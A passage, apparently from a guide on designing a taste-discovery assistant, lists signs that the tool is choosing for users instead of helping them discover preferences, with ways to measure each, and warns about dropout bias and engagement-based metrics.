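A tool built to help people discover their tastes can still end up choosing for them. A team should look for these signs:

| Sign of failure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Users copy the assistant's forecast | Show the forecast before the guess to a random few, and see how much closer their guesses are to it |
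| Users don't get better at predicting | Compare their average miss on new activities early and late, and with a random group who only keep a diary |
| Users explore only when prompted | Turn off suggestions for a month and count what they try, compared with people who never had the tool |
| Trials are too alike | Label the activities and calculate the average distance between them, as for Ruth's songs |
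| The assistant asks about things users can't judge yet | Count "I don't know" answers that don't lead to an example or explanation |
| Profiles stop changing | Check whether an entry changes after ratings that contradict it |
| Users never settle on anything | Count people who keep starting new activities but return to none, and ask whether they are enjoying the search |

The last sign is ambiguous because some people would be happy to keep trying new hobbies indefinitely. The assistant should suggest that the others return to the hobby they have liked most so far.

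The team should count people who quit when it makes these comparisons. If everyone who hated the trials leaves in week two, the week-six average will overstate how much users liked them.

A company that builds such a tool shouldn't judge it by how often people use it. Someone who joins a choir and never opens the app again may be the tool's best result, but she will appear in the company's figures as a lost customer. The company could avoid that problem by charging for a six-week programme instead of a monthly subscription.
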